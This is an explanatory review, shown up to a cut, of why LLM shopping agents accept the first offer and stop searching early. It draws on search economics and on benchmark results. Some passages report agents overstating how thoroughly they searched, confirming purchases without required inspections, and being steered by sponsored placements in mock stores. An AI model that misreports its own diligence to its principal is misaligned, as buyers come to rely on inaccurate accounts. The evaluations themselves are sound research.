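# First-offer acceptance and truncated search by LLM buyer agents

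## What does a buyer agent do, and when should it stop searching?

A buyer agent is a program that shops on behalf of a person, called its principal. It searches, questions sellers, compares their offers and pays. Today's buyer agents run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can read a product page or a seller's message and answer in ordinary language. Early versions are already on the market. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's Operator, now ChatGPT's agent mode, and Amazon's Rufus as tools that can take over complicated searches and comparisons for shoppers.

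Buyer agents appeal mostly because they save effort. Someone who wants quotes from three caterers may have to make three phone calls, while a program could question thirty using only some computing time. In tests, though, agents have often not used this advantage. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested LLM agents in a simulated market and found that most models contacted only a small share of the sellers they could reach. The models also made worse choices as the list of sellers grew, and all of them strongly favoured the first offer they received.

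A buyer agent can be right to stop searching early, because each further search takes time or money, and at some point the likely gain no longer justifies it. Between 1961 and 1979, economists worked out where that point lies for human shoppers and job seekers, and the same calculation applies to a program.

### One purchase, from request to payment

Alice Babel, an invented customer in Bansal and colleagues' market, wants a Crispy Flautas Plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent starts with her request, the average price of the dish, and an instruction to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. It does not know which restaurants qualify or what each one charges.

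The agent begins with a search query, and the market returns names and short descriptions of restaurants, ten to a page. These restaurants make up the consideration set, the options the agent can compare. The agent often contacts or inspects far fewer of them. *Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2021) uses "consideration set" more narrowly, for products the shopper has fully inspected, and puts those the shopper knows only in part into an "awareness set". The wider sense is more useful for buyer agents because it separates the number of options offered from the number inspected.

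The agent can already stop too early at this step, by never looking past the first page of results. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built mock shopping sites that favour certain products through sponsored slots, skewed rankings and similar devices, and compared each site with a neutral copy without them. In the largest store, with 2,112 products on 88 result pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs on the neutral copy. On the steered version, it stopped on page 1 in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the stated requirements, although the best product was on a later page.

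Alice's agent can then message a restaurant to ask whether it has live music, what the flautas cost, and so on. Lucier and colleagues model this stage as a series of pass/fail checks, each of which takes some human time or tokens, the units of text that an LLM processes. This is the search cost, meaning the money, time or computation needed for one more quote or inspection. At this stage, the agent can stop too early by messaging too few sellers or by asking each one too few questions.

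A restaurant that wants the order sends an offer listing items, quantities and prices, which the agent can accept by paying. (Bansal and colleagues call this a "proposal".) Offers arrive at different times, and the agent has to fetch its messages to see them. If it finds only one offer, it can pay, or it can wait and check again. First-offer acceptance means paying for that offer without waiting for or comparing any others.

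The agent can't undo a purchase after paying, because the market has no refund action. A purchase has fit only if it meets all of the principal's requirements. If the agent buys the flautas from a place with outdoor seating but no music, Alice's need counts as unmet, but she has still paid. Her consumer surplus, the value of the purchase to her minus the price, is then negative.

An agent can search widely and still buy too soon because it hasn't checked a fact the choice depends on. Li and colleagues tested this with a product whose search result showed only the basic version's price. The price of the requested version appeared only on the product's own page. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Terra, a weaker model in the same family as Sol, bought a worse product in 35 of 60 runs, and it was always this one. In 23 other failed runs, the agent found the best product but dropped it after misreading,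 forgetting or misjudging a decisive fact. Most often, it confused the list price with the price the buyer would pay.

A model runs inside a harness, the code that supplies its tools, messages and instructions and determines when it acts. Sometimes the harness, rather than the model, ends the search. The test described in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ends as soon as the agent puts any product in the cart, or after ten actions, so the agent cannot add a product and keep browsing as a human shopper can. Such a test can still show which product an agent prefers, but it is a poor guide to how long the agent would have searched without those limits.

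### Arrival, place and number

Three habits can all produce a purchase from "the first" seller, and it takes some care to tell them apart.

- First-offer acceptance concerns time. The agent pays the seller whose offer reaches it first.
- A list-position effect concerns place. The agent prefers an option because of where it stands in a displayed list.
- Inspecting few options concerns number. The agent looks at two restaurants when it could look at twenty, whichever two they are.

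Suppose Alice's agent sees a list of five restaurants and the fourth replies first. If the agent pays it at once, that is first-offer acceptance with no list-position effect. If the agent had first written to all five, its count of sellers contacted would be as high as possible, but it would still have compared no offers. An agent that writes to two restaurants, waits for both offers and takes the cheaper one has considered few options but has not rushed to accept the first offer. An agent that collects all five offers and picks the one at the top of the list, despite a cheaper one below it, has a problem that more searching would not fix.

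Sales figures alone cannot distinguish these cases. Greminger shows that shoppers with no preference for items at the top of a list still buy more of them, because they stop searching before they discover the items further down. A test of list position therefore has to hold everything else fixed. Bansal and colleagues varied only the order of three identical businesses in the search results, and separately measured the effect of the order in which offers arrived. The strongest models of 2025 chose about evenly across the three list positions but strongly favoured the first offer to arrive.

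More recent evidence suggests that placement can matter even among products the agent has looked at. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents visited it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they visited it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The 15 extra visits are too few to explain the 48 extra purchases. But because the slot was both high up and sponsored, the test can't separate the effect of position from that of sponsorship.

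Psychologists and economists have names for similar human habits. Satisficing is taking the first option that meets a preset standard. Anchoring is the pull of a first number on later judgements or on the final price. Choice overload occurs when having more options leads people to choose worse, put off choosing, or feel less satisfied with their choice. These terms are easy to misapply. A satisficer rejects offers below the standard, so an agent that accepts anything is not satisficing. Bansal and colleagues call the preference for first offers "severe anchoring", but an agent that never looks at a second offer has made no later judgement for the first price to distort.

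### How many sellers to ask

The modern theory of shopping around starts with George Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961), which began from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, after a normal amount of haggling, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for identical Chevrolets, with an average of $2,436. A buyer who picks one dealer at random and pays the quoted price can expect to pay the average. Each additional quote lowers the best price the buyer can expect, but by less than the one before.

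In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The expected lowest price is $2.50 with one quote, $2.25 with two and $2.125 with three. The buyer should keep adding sellers until the expected drop in price from one more quote, times the quantity bought, is less than the cost of getting that quote, which for people is mostly time. Economists call this fixed-sample search because the buyer decides in advance how many quotes to get, collects them all and buys at the lowest price.

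A slightly richer example will serve for the rest of the theory. Let prices for some item lie anywhere between $10 and $20, all equally likely, and let every seller's item suit the buyer equally well. The chance that one quote comes in above some price p is (20 − p)/10. The chance that n independent quotes all do is that fraction raised to the power n. Integrating this chance from $10 to $20 and adding the $10 floor gives the expected lowest price:

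10 + 10/(n + 1)

The expected lowest price is then $15 with one quote, $12.50 with three and $10.91 with ten. The second quote lowers it by $1.67, the third by 83 cents and the tenth by only 9 cents. If each quote costs 80 cents, the buyer should get three, because a fourth would save only 50 cents. With three quotes, the buyer spends $14.90 on average: $12.50 for the item and $2.40 for the quotes.

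### The reservation price

This plan can be wasteful because a buyer who has committed to three quotes will pay for the second and third even if the first is $10.05. It would be better to decide after each quote whether to continue.

McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, solved that problem for a person looking for work who knows the range of wages and receives one offer at a time. The best policy has a single cutoff: turn down every offer below it and take the first one above it. If c is the cost of one more offer, x the size of an offer, φ(x) the probability density of offers and ε the cutoff, then

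c = ∫ (x − ε) φ(x) dx, over all offers x above ε.

The right-hand side is the expected gain from one more offer for someone who already holds an offer worth ε. At the cutoff, that gain equals the cost of getting another offer, so it is not worth waiting for one when the offer in hand is worth more than the cutoff.

A buyer wants low prices where a job seeker wants high wages, so the equation turns round. The cutoff becomes the reservation price, the highest price at which it is better to buy now than to pay for another quote. Take the $10 to $20 market again, with a quote of r dollars in hand. Another quote helps only if it comes in below r, and the expected saving works out as (r − 10)²/20. Setting this equal to c gives

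r = 10 + √(20c)

for any cost up to $5. The chance that a given quote falls at or below r is (r − 10)/10. McCall showed that the expected number of offers is one divided by the chance of an acceptable one, so the buyer needs 10/(r − 10) quotes on average.

| Cost of one more quote | Reservation price | Share of first offers worth taking | Quotes needed, on average | Average price paid | Price plus cost of quotes |
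|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $11 | 10% | 10 | $10.50 | $11 |
| $0.80 | $14 | 40% | 2.5 | $12 | $14 |
| $5 | $20 | 100% | 1 | $15 | $20 |

When each quote costs 80 cents, a buyer who decides after each one whether to continue spends $14 in total, compared with $14.90 under the best fixed plan. That buyer pays less for the item and asks for fewer quotes.

Truncated search means ending a search when another quote would be worth more to the principal than it costs. When an agent pays $14, one more quote would have saved 80 cents on average. The agent has therefore truncated its search if a quote costs 5 cents, but has stopped at exactly the right point if a quote costs 80 cents. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the agent truncated its search.

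Even a perfect buyer that pays 5 cents per quote accepts the first offer one time in ten, because that is how often the offer is below its $11 cutoff. A single purchase from the first seller to reply is therefore not evidence of a fault. A first-offer acceptance rate well above what prices and search costs can justify would be, as would acceptance that does not vary with the price.

Fixed-sample search still suits a buyer who can ask many sellers at once, which a program can do more easily than a person with a telephone. Suppose Alice's agent has written to five restaurants and received one offer. The requests have already been sent, so getting the other four quotes takes only waiting and the computation needed to read them. Because another quote now takes less effort than it did at the start, the case for paying immediately is weaker. That case becomes strong again if Alice is hungry or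 the offer is about to lapse.

### Sellers that differ, and prices nobody knows

In the example, every seller looks the same until it quotes. Real sellers differ beforehand, since one has a reputation for low prices and another probably lacks the live music, so the buyer has to decide whom to ask as well as when to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this more general problem, using closed boxes with unknown rewards and a fee for opening each. Each box's reservation price is calculated much as before, using only that box's fee, delay and range of rewards. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. For a shopper, the reward is the value of the item minus its price, so the seller to ask first is the one where a very good deal is likely enough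 to justify the fee and delay.

The resulting order can start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm chooses between two research projects. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with even odds. Omega takes twice as long, costs 20, and has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm stops searching, and if it fails, the firm can still turn to alpha. Similarly, it can be best for a buyer to first contact a seller whose prices vary widely, even if its average price is higher, as long as the steadier seller's offer remains available.

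Koiso and Otani (2024), in *An MPEC Estimator for the Sequential Search Model*, set out the policy as three rules, for selection, stopping and choice. The choice rule is to buy the best of the options inspected. Agents in Li and colleagues' tests broke this rule when they found the best product and then persuaded themselves not to buy it. The policy still applies when an inspection reveals only part of what an option is worth. For example, a diner can confirm in advance that a restaurant has live music, but can't know how the food tastes until dinner. Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, show that the searcher then applies the same rules to expected values.

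A harder problem is that all these rules require the buyer to know how prices vary. Stigler recognized this but left it to others. McCall showed that a searcher who is too optimistic about the range of prices searches too long, while one who is too pessimistic stops too soon. Suppose an agent in the $10 to $20 market wrongly believes that prices run from $14 to $24. If each quote costs 5 cents, the agent will correctly apply the formula but get a reservation price of $15 instead of $11. It will then accept half of all first offers and pay $12.50 on average, when it could have paid $10.50. This looks like impatience to an observer, although the agent's only error is its belief about prices.

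Alice's agent knows the average price of the dish, but its instructions don't include the spread. An average of $15 could come from a market where prices run from $10 to $20 or from one where they run from $14.50 to $15.50. If each quote costs 5 cents, the reservation price is $11 in the wide market and about $14.82 in the narrow one, so an offer of $14.50 is poor in the wide market but the best possible in the narrow one.

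A buyer can learn the spread of prices as it searches by revising its beliefs after each quote. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) gives conditions under which a simple cutoff is still optimal for such a buyer. The more confident the buyer is that low prices are available, the lower its cutoff should be. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar learning rule to deciding how many answers an LLM should generate before a program picks the best one. The method cut the average number of answers by up to 80% with little loss of quality, so such a rule is practical for a program to run. It starts with no knowledge of how much the answers vary in quality, so it has to see three before it can decide whether to stop. Similarly, a buyer agent that knows nothing about a market can't tell from one offer whether the price is good.

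### When the first offer is good enough

Accepting every first offer makes sense only if another quote costs at least as much as it would be expected to save a buyer holding the worst offer in the market. That expected saving is the highest price minus the average price. It is $5 in the $10 to $20 example, and it was $79 in 1959 dollars for Stigler's Chevrolets. A few thousand tokens of computation cost far less than either amount, but a busy person's afternoon might be worth that much. This is one reason why accepting the first offer can be sensible for a person but a poor habit for a program buying on their behalf.

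When all offers are identical, the highest price equals the average price, so the principal loses nothing if the agent takes the first offer, however little it would cost to get another quote. An experiment with identical sellers can therefore show that an agent habitually takes the first offer, but it cannot measure any loss from that habit.

Buying from the first seller that fits can also be the best policy when prices are public and only the fit is uncertain. In Lucier and colleagues' model, any product that meets the need is worth the same to a given consumer, who ranks sellers by price and the expected cost of finding out whether they fit, then buys from the first to pass every check. The policy depends on this ranking. Suppose one restaurant charges $12 and has an 80% chance of meeting all Alice's requirements, while another charges $11 and has a 25% chance. If an enquiry costs 50 cents,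 her agent should ask the $12 restaurant first and stop searching if it fits. If an enquiry costs 5 cents, the agent should start with the $11 restaurant. Even if the $12 restaurant happens to reply first and fits, the agent should still spend 5 cents to ask the other, because a 25% chance of saving $1 is worth 25 cents.

The buyer does not control the order in which offers arrive, so that order is not a ranking of that kind. The formulas for the $10 to $20 market treat each quote as a random draw, and Li and colleagues note that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable as long as the first results are an unbiased sample. If fast sellers charge the same as slow ones on average, the first offer is as representative as any other. If fast sellers charge more, the formulas underestimate the value of another quote, and the agent should wait longer.

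## Do buyer agents take the first offer they receive?

In the main test of this question, which Bansal and colleagues published in October 2025, buyer agents took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of purchases. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published rerun on a 2026 model. It is also unclear why the agents bought so quickly. The models may tend to pay whoever answers first. But the offers may have been identical, the agents may have compared prices before any formal offer arrived, or the harness may have encouraged them to buy.

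### The simulated market

Every buyer and seller in Magentic Marketplace is an LLM agent. The sellers are fictional Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Bansal and colleagues built the market in two sizes, one with 33 buyers and 99 sellers and the other with 100 buyers and 300.

Both sizes have three sellers per buyer because of how the researchers generated the data. Their program creates a customer who wants one to three dishes or services, plus one or two amenities such as outdoor seating. It then creates candidate sellers for that customer, each offering everything the customer wants to order and some unrelated items, with prices set independently of the other sellers' prices. Only some of the candidates also have the required amenities. No customer's order is part of another's, so an offer tailored to one customer will not satisfy another. A buyer agent therefore has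 only a handful of suitable sellers to find, and their prices differ.

Agents have five actions: search, send a text message, send an offer, pay, and receive messages. Only buyers can search and pay, and only sellers can send offers. A seller can't contact a buyer first, so every purchase starts with a buyer agent choosing which seller to message.

Each buyer agent, like Alice's, aimed to get the lowest price from a business that met every requirement. The researchers scored the results by valuing a purchase that fit the requirements at twice the average total price of the items. If an order costs $11 on average, a fitting purchase is worth $22 to the customer. A customer who pays $9 for it gains $13, and one who pays $13 gains $9. A customer who pays $9 for something that doesn't fit loses the full $9. Under this scoring, an agent that checks fit carefully but pays little attention to price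 can still do fairly well.

### First, second and third offers

To test the effect of arrival order, Bansal and colleagues recorded whether each buyer agent paid for the first, second or third offer it received. An agent that ignored arrival order would choose each about a third of the time. In a blog post about the study, Bansal and colleagues gave these rates for six models:

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
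|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-14B often failed to complete any payment, so its zeros do not show that it waited for a better deal. When Bansal and colleagues read seven of its trials by hand, they found that it sometimes ended the task before paying. GPT-5, which they used in other experiments, is not in this chart.

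First-offer rates varied somewhat between restaurants and contractors. Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60%, when hiring contractors. It chose the third offer 13.3% of the time, which leaves at most 26.7% for the second.

Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that first-offer acceptance gives response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. With contractors, GPT-4.1 was only about 4.5 times as likely to choose the first offer as the third. In the table, the ratio is between 12 and 14 for Sonnet 4.5, Gemini and GPT-OSS-20B. It can't be calculated for GPT-4o or Qwen3-4B, because neither ever chose the third offer. In a later talk, Bansal and colleagues described the first-offer rate as "almost 80 to 100%", which also leaves out GPT-4.1's result with contractors.

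These percentages may be based on few purchases. All the rates in the table, and the two for GPT-4.1, are multiples of one fifteenth. The researchers ran each experiment five times, so three purchases per run, or 15 per model, would produce this pattern, but 30 or 45 per model could as well.

If there were only 15 purchases, most of the findings would still be hard to attribute to chance. GPT-OSS-20B would have chosen the first offer 12 times, and an agent with no preference would do so at least that often in only about one of every 3,500 sets of 15 purchases. The evidence for GPT-4.1 with contractors would be weaker, since nine or more first-offer purchases out of 15 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The ratios would also be sensitive to single purchases. Gemini's 13-to-1 ratio would depend on one purchase from the third seller, and it would have been 6 to 1 if one first-offer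 purchase had gone to that seller instead.

### Place in the list

Bansal and colleagues tested list position separately. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, but Qwen3-4B chose the last one listed 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

The researchers suggest that the stronger models can weigh the search results together instead of working down the list. But first-offer acceptance could produce the same even split. If an agent writes to all three businesses and pays whichever replies first, purchases would spread evenly over the list however carelessly the agent read it, because identical businesses are equally likely to reply first. A small test could also miss a moderate preference. With 15 purchases, a business with no advantage would get seven or more by chance about one time in five.

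The effect of position is easier to see when an agent can view every option at once, because it has no replies to wait for. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models the same hotel choices in different orders, and five of them picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever its price or quality. All five were small open-weight models. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features. In other randomized tests of shopping agents, the favoured position differed between providers and even between versions of a model.

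A model could pass Kireyev's test and still be influenced by position. The highest rate among the 23 was 80.7%, where 50% would mean order had no effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an agent will pay for a product because of a marketing cue, also reports a strong bias towards options that come first. List order therefore still affects some shopping agents in 2026, but neither study presented offers one after another.

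### Were the offers worth comparing?

Bansal and colleagues say that the businesses were identical in the list-position test, but not whether they were identical in the arrival-order test. In the project's documentation, Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol* covers the actions available to agents, *Agents* covers the loop that runs them, and *run* covers the command that starts an experiment, but none of these pages describes the arrival-order test.

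If the three offers were identical, taking the first cost the customer nothing, and the test provides no evidence that speed beats quality.

Still, an agent with only one offer can't know that the next two will be the same. In the earlier example of a market where all prices from $10 to $20 are equally likely, an agent that holds an average offer of $15 can expect to save $1.25 by seeing one more offer, or $2.08 by seeing two. Paying immediately gives up that expected saving, even if both later offers turn out to be $15 too.

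Similar opening offers can also lead to very different final prices if the parties bargain. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives an example with the roles reversed, where an LLM agent sells to one of three buyers. In one transcript, the buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The seller pursued the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never engaged the other two, one of whom had a budget of $40.11.

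The researchers then trained the seller to negotiate. In one transcript after training, it held out for its list price of $34.99 with all three buyers for the first three turns. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and eventually to $32.50. The untrained seller's behavior was not first-offer acceptance, because it had chosen the highest bid rather than the earliest. But buyers in Magentic Marketplace can also negotiate by text, so an agent that pays for the first of three identical offers might miss a seller willing to go lower.

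If the offers did differ, the findings are more worrying. When three suitable, differently priced offers arrive in random order, an agent that always takes the first would miss a cheaper one in about two purchases out of three.

That calculation requires three suitable offers, but in the ordinary market some customers may have only one seller that meets all their requirements. If the agent asks about amenities first and requests an offer only from that seller, accepting it would count as a first-offer purchase even though the agent had nothing to compare it with. To interpret the percentages, readers would need to know how many suitable offers each agent received or could have received.

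### Comparing prices before the first offer

Another result from the same study is hard to explain if the agents simply bought from whichever business answered first. In one version of the market, each buyer agent started with the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents' results with a benchmark that picked at random among the businesses with all the required items and amenities.

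If fast sellers charge the same as slow ones on average, an agent that always accepts the first offer that fits should do about as well as the benchmark, because both are in effect choosing at random. In their blog post, Bansal and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 beat the benchmark and came close to the best possible result. Yet the rates they reported for the arrival-order test show that Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer at least 93% of the time.

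One possible explanation is that the agents compared prices before they received any formal offers. A seller can list its menu prices in an ordinary text message, so an agent could ask three restaurants for their prices, choose the cheapest suitable restaurant, and request an offer only from it. The agent would then pay for the first offer it received, having already compared prices. The agents might also have beaten the benchmark by bargaining with a single seller.

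Bansal and colleagues take a 100% first-offer rate to mean that the agents never waited to compare alternatives. The rate alone does not establish this, because it measures which offer an agent accepted, not what the agent had read beforehand. Researchers who rerun the test could check whether the agent already knew the other sellers' prices by reading individual conversations in the marketplace software's viewer.

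### Did the harness encourage early buying?

According to Microsoft, the harness in the documented version of the marketplace runs the buyer agent in a continuous loop and prompts the model to choose its next action at every step, whether or not a message has arrived. An agent that has received one offer can check for more, so early purchases in this version can't be explained by a harness that prompts the agent to respond as soon as an offer arrives.

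A buyer agent also has plenty of chances to check for the remaining offers. Microsoft's default limit is 100 steps per buyer agent. The published experiments may have used a different limit, but with only three sellers, an agent would need few extra steps.

On the other hand, the harness does little to encourage waiting. The actions that Microsoft lists don't let an agent pause until a reply arrives or see which offers are still pending. An agent that has written to three sellers can work out that two haven't answered, but it can't predict when or whether they will. Its best option is to keep checking its messages. The instruction to find the lowest price gives it a reason to do this, although the documented instruction doesn't explicitly require it to collect several offers first.

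Microsoft's documentation includes an example of first-offer acceptance. In its description of a typical purchase, a buyer agent writes to each business it has found, one replies with an offer, and the buyer accepts and pays. The description doesn't mention waiting for other replies. If the models received a similar example in their instructions, they may have been following it.

The agents' speed may also have affected the results. Seller agents check for messages, use an LLM to write their replies, and pause between checks when they have nothing to answer. If three sellers reply after three, five and eight seconds, a buyer agent that checks its messages after four seconds will find one offer, while one that checks after ten seconds will find all three.

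If both agents pay for the earliest offer, both purchases count as first-offer acceptance. The faster agent bought before it could compare offers. The slower one had fetched all three and may have chosen the first because it was at the top of its messages, which would be a list-position effect. The arrival order of the winning offer isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but a record of which offers each agent had fetched before paying would be.

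Bansal and colleagues report first-offer acceptance in both proprietary and open-source models. They suggest it may reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. But every model worked in the same marketplace towards the same goal, so a feature of the set-up could also explain why so many behaved alike.

However, the set-up did not completely determine the outcome. GPT-4.1 passed over the first offer in up to 40% of contractor purchases, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B never did, according to the rates in the table. In their blog post, Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the marketplace's design as well as the agents' abilities.

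### The closest evidence from 2026

Li and colleagues ran the closest test on newer models, using mock shopping sites that steered agents towards certain products. They reviewed 200 randomly chosen runs from the initial request to the purchase. In the failed runs, the agent often compared only a few of the visible products before buying one that met the stated requirements, while successful agents searched more widely.

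Agents in both groups often said they had searched enough. Li and colleagues conclude that their decisions to stop were poorly matched to how much of the store they had seen. A principal therefore can't rely on an agent's claim that it has searched enough.

This makes it less likely that buying too early was limited to 2025 models or caused only by Magentic Marketplace's harness. But the agents in these stores could browse all the products from the start, and never had to decide whether to pay for one offer before others arrived.

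## How much do buyer agents look at before they buy?

We can measure how widely a buyer agent searches by counting the sellers it contacts, the product pages it opens, and the facts it requests about each product. These counts can differ a lot within one purchase. For example, an agent might write to thirty restaurants but ask each one only for a price. In published tests, agents often look at much less than they could have. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much effort another look would take and how likely it is to change the choice.

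### Sellers contacted

Bansal and colleagues gave buyer agents search results listing three to a hundred businesses and counted how many businesses each agent wrote to. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, wrote to a small fraction of the businesses however long the list was, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every business it was offered.

Contacting more sellers did not help Gemini's customers, and the researchers found no link across the models between the number of sellers contacted and how good the results were. They suggest that GPT-4.1 was good at guessing which businesses to write to, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 contacted fewer of the right ones as the list grew. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this experiment, so it might have performed differently at a higher setting.

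Contacting a small fraction of the businesses can be the right policy in this market because each customer has only about three candidate sellers. A buyer that knew which three would ignore the other 97 on a list of a hundred.

But the agent doesn't know which three they are. The researchers' sample description praises a restaurant's salsas and cocktails but doesn't mention its live music. The market's search engine matches on menu items, so a high rank may indicate that a restaurant serves the dish, but not that it has the amenities. If all three candidates are on the list and the agent writes to five businesses at random, it will miss all three about 86% of the time. If the search engine has put them at the top, messaging the first five is enough. A better measure would be the share of the suitable sellers on its list that the agent contacted.

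A high contact count also doesn't show that an agent compared offers. In the separate test of arrival order, Gemini usually paid for the first offer it received.

### Pages and searches

The best evidence on how many results pages agents view comes from Li and colleagues' mock stores, where newer models could browse freely. Each results page in the largest store lists 24 of the 2,112 products, about 1% of the catalogue. In all 50 runs on the steered version, GPT-5.6-Sol bought without going past page 1. In another 100 runs on the same five shopping tasks, it never went past page 3.

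The harness did not force the agent to stop there. Agents had 250 steps and no time limit, and no run used all its steps. The stores had robot checks like those on real shopping sites, and an agent that opened all 88 results pages within five minutes would have triggered one, but only about 1% of runs triggered a check.

The model could also search further, since on the neutral copy of the store it usually bought the best product, which was never on the first page there either. On the steered version, products the platform favoured filled the first page, many of them with badges, discounts or popularity cues. The same model can therefore search well in one store and barely at all in another with the same products, so a single figure for "pages viewed" would depend on the store as much as on the model.

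Page counts can also mislead because agents can sort and filter results. In these tasks, the best product beats every other qualifying product on each of the shopper's preferences. An agent looking for the lightest laptop under $1,000 could sort by weight and buy the first one under that price, so one page of sorted results can be more useful to it than eighty unsorted pages.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed counts across several models. It sets 662 shopping tasks using a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products. The shopper's request contains only some of the requirements, so the agent has to find the others in a stored profile or by asking the shopper. The agent has ten tools, including search, product details and customer reviews, and must recommend one product within 100 calls.

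| Model | Average calls | Median calls | Runs finished | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9 | 16 | 84.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.1 | 20 | 99.4% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.2 | 28 | 88.7% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5 | 24.4 | 15 | 97.7% | 39.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 31.3 | 21 | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.5 | 12.5 | 100% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.3 | 16 | 100% | 19.5% |

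The averages are higher than the medians because a few runs were very long. Opus averaged 34 calls, but half its runs took 16 or fewer, which is not many for a task that involves reading a profile, searching a huge catalogue and checking reviews.

Models that made more calls did not always do better. Kimi made about 13 more calls per task than GPT-5.4 and scored almost the same. Opus, Kimi and MiniMax ran 15 to 17 searches per task and asked the shopper questions in only 10% to 20% of tasks. GPT-5.4 searched less and asked the shopper questions in every task, usually near the start. Nearly every model also read the profile, but asking early did not make the GPT models better at meeting the hidden requirements. GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the request itself but only about 70% of the hidden ones.

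Du and colleagues also estimated how much the later calls improved accuracy. Cutting every run off after 50 calls would have lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points for Opus and 4.0 for Kimi. Calls 76 to 100 added only 0.57 points on average across the seven models. This resembles Stigler's result that each additional price quote is worth less than the one before.

The estimate doesn't establish that the agents searched enough, because it covers only the calls they made and not what they would have gained from more. Fewer than 5% of runs reached the limit, so most ended because the agent decided it was done. An agent that stopped after 12 calls with the wrong charger might well have found the right one after 20 more.

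Evidence on commercial agents is thinner. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa tested several of them on purchases such as televisions and laptops, and they failed nearly half the time. The Gemini and Muse agents scored highest. The failure rate is a poor measure of how much an agent searches, because an agent can compare many televisions and then fail at checkout, or buy the first one it sees and happen to get a good one.

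### Facts about each product

An agent can open the right page and still miss the relevant fact. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a test shop called Tool-Lab to see which facts agents look for. A model has to request each product attribute separately, so the researchers can see what it asked for as well as what it chose. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight LLMs chose between coffees. Some were told to find the lowest price per unit of weight, while others were given a vaguer goal. Requests were either free or carried a simulated charge of $10 each.

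The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price, averaged over all eight.

| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and the charge applied, the models often left out the package weight and the cents. The shop had split each price into dollars and cents, which no real shop does, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in one field, where models could still leave out the weight.

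That omission can change which product the agent picks. Suppose one bag of coffee costs $12 for 250 grams and another costs $15 for 500 grams. The first costs $48 a kilogram and the second $30. An agent that retrieves only prices will pick the first bag as the better deal.

Agents seem to skip a check altogether less often when looking is free. Some of Du and colleagues' tasks include a requirement that only customer reviews can confirm, for example that a charger works both upright and lying flat. Agents recommended a valid product but failed such a requirement 376 times. The agent had skipped searching the product's reviews in only 26 of those cases. In 164 it had searched and found no matching text, and in the other 186 it had retrieved some review text.

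Retrieving text was often not enough either. The researchers checked 104 of the failures in which the agent had some review text, and only 28 had text that supported the requirement. In the other 76, the agent found nothing that settled the question and recommended the product anyway. Counting the facts an agent requested would therefore include checks it never completed.

A second-hand item's condition is often the most important thing to check. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a resale market in which agents buy from and sell to each other. A buyer that has arranged to meet the seller can inspect the item before confirming the purchase, but doesn't have to. The researchers count it as a safety failure if an agent tries to confirm before the meeting without having inspected the item, or tries to confirm a shipped purchase before its delivery date.

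In three markets run for 30 simulated days using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, agents confirmed deals without the required evidence even under ordinary instructions. In follow-up runs with the same instructions, 15.4% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to went through even though the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition. A buyer dealing with sellers like these has good reason to wait for some evidence before confirming.

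### When a $10 look isn't worth it

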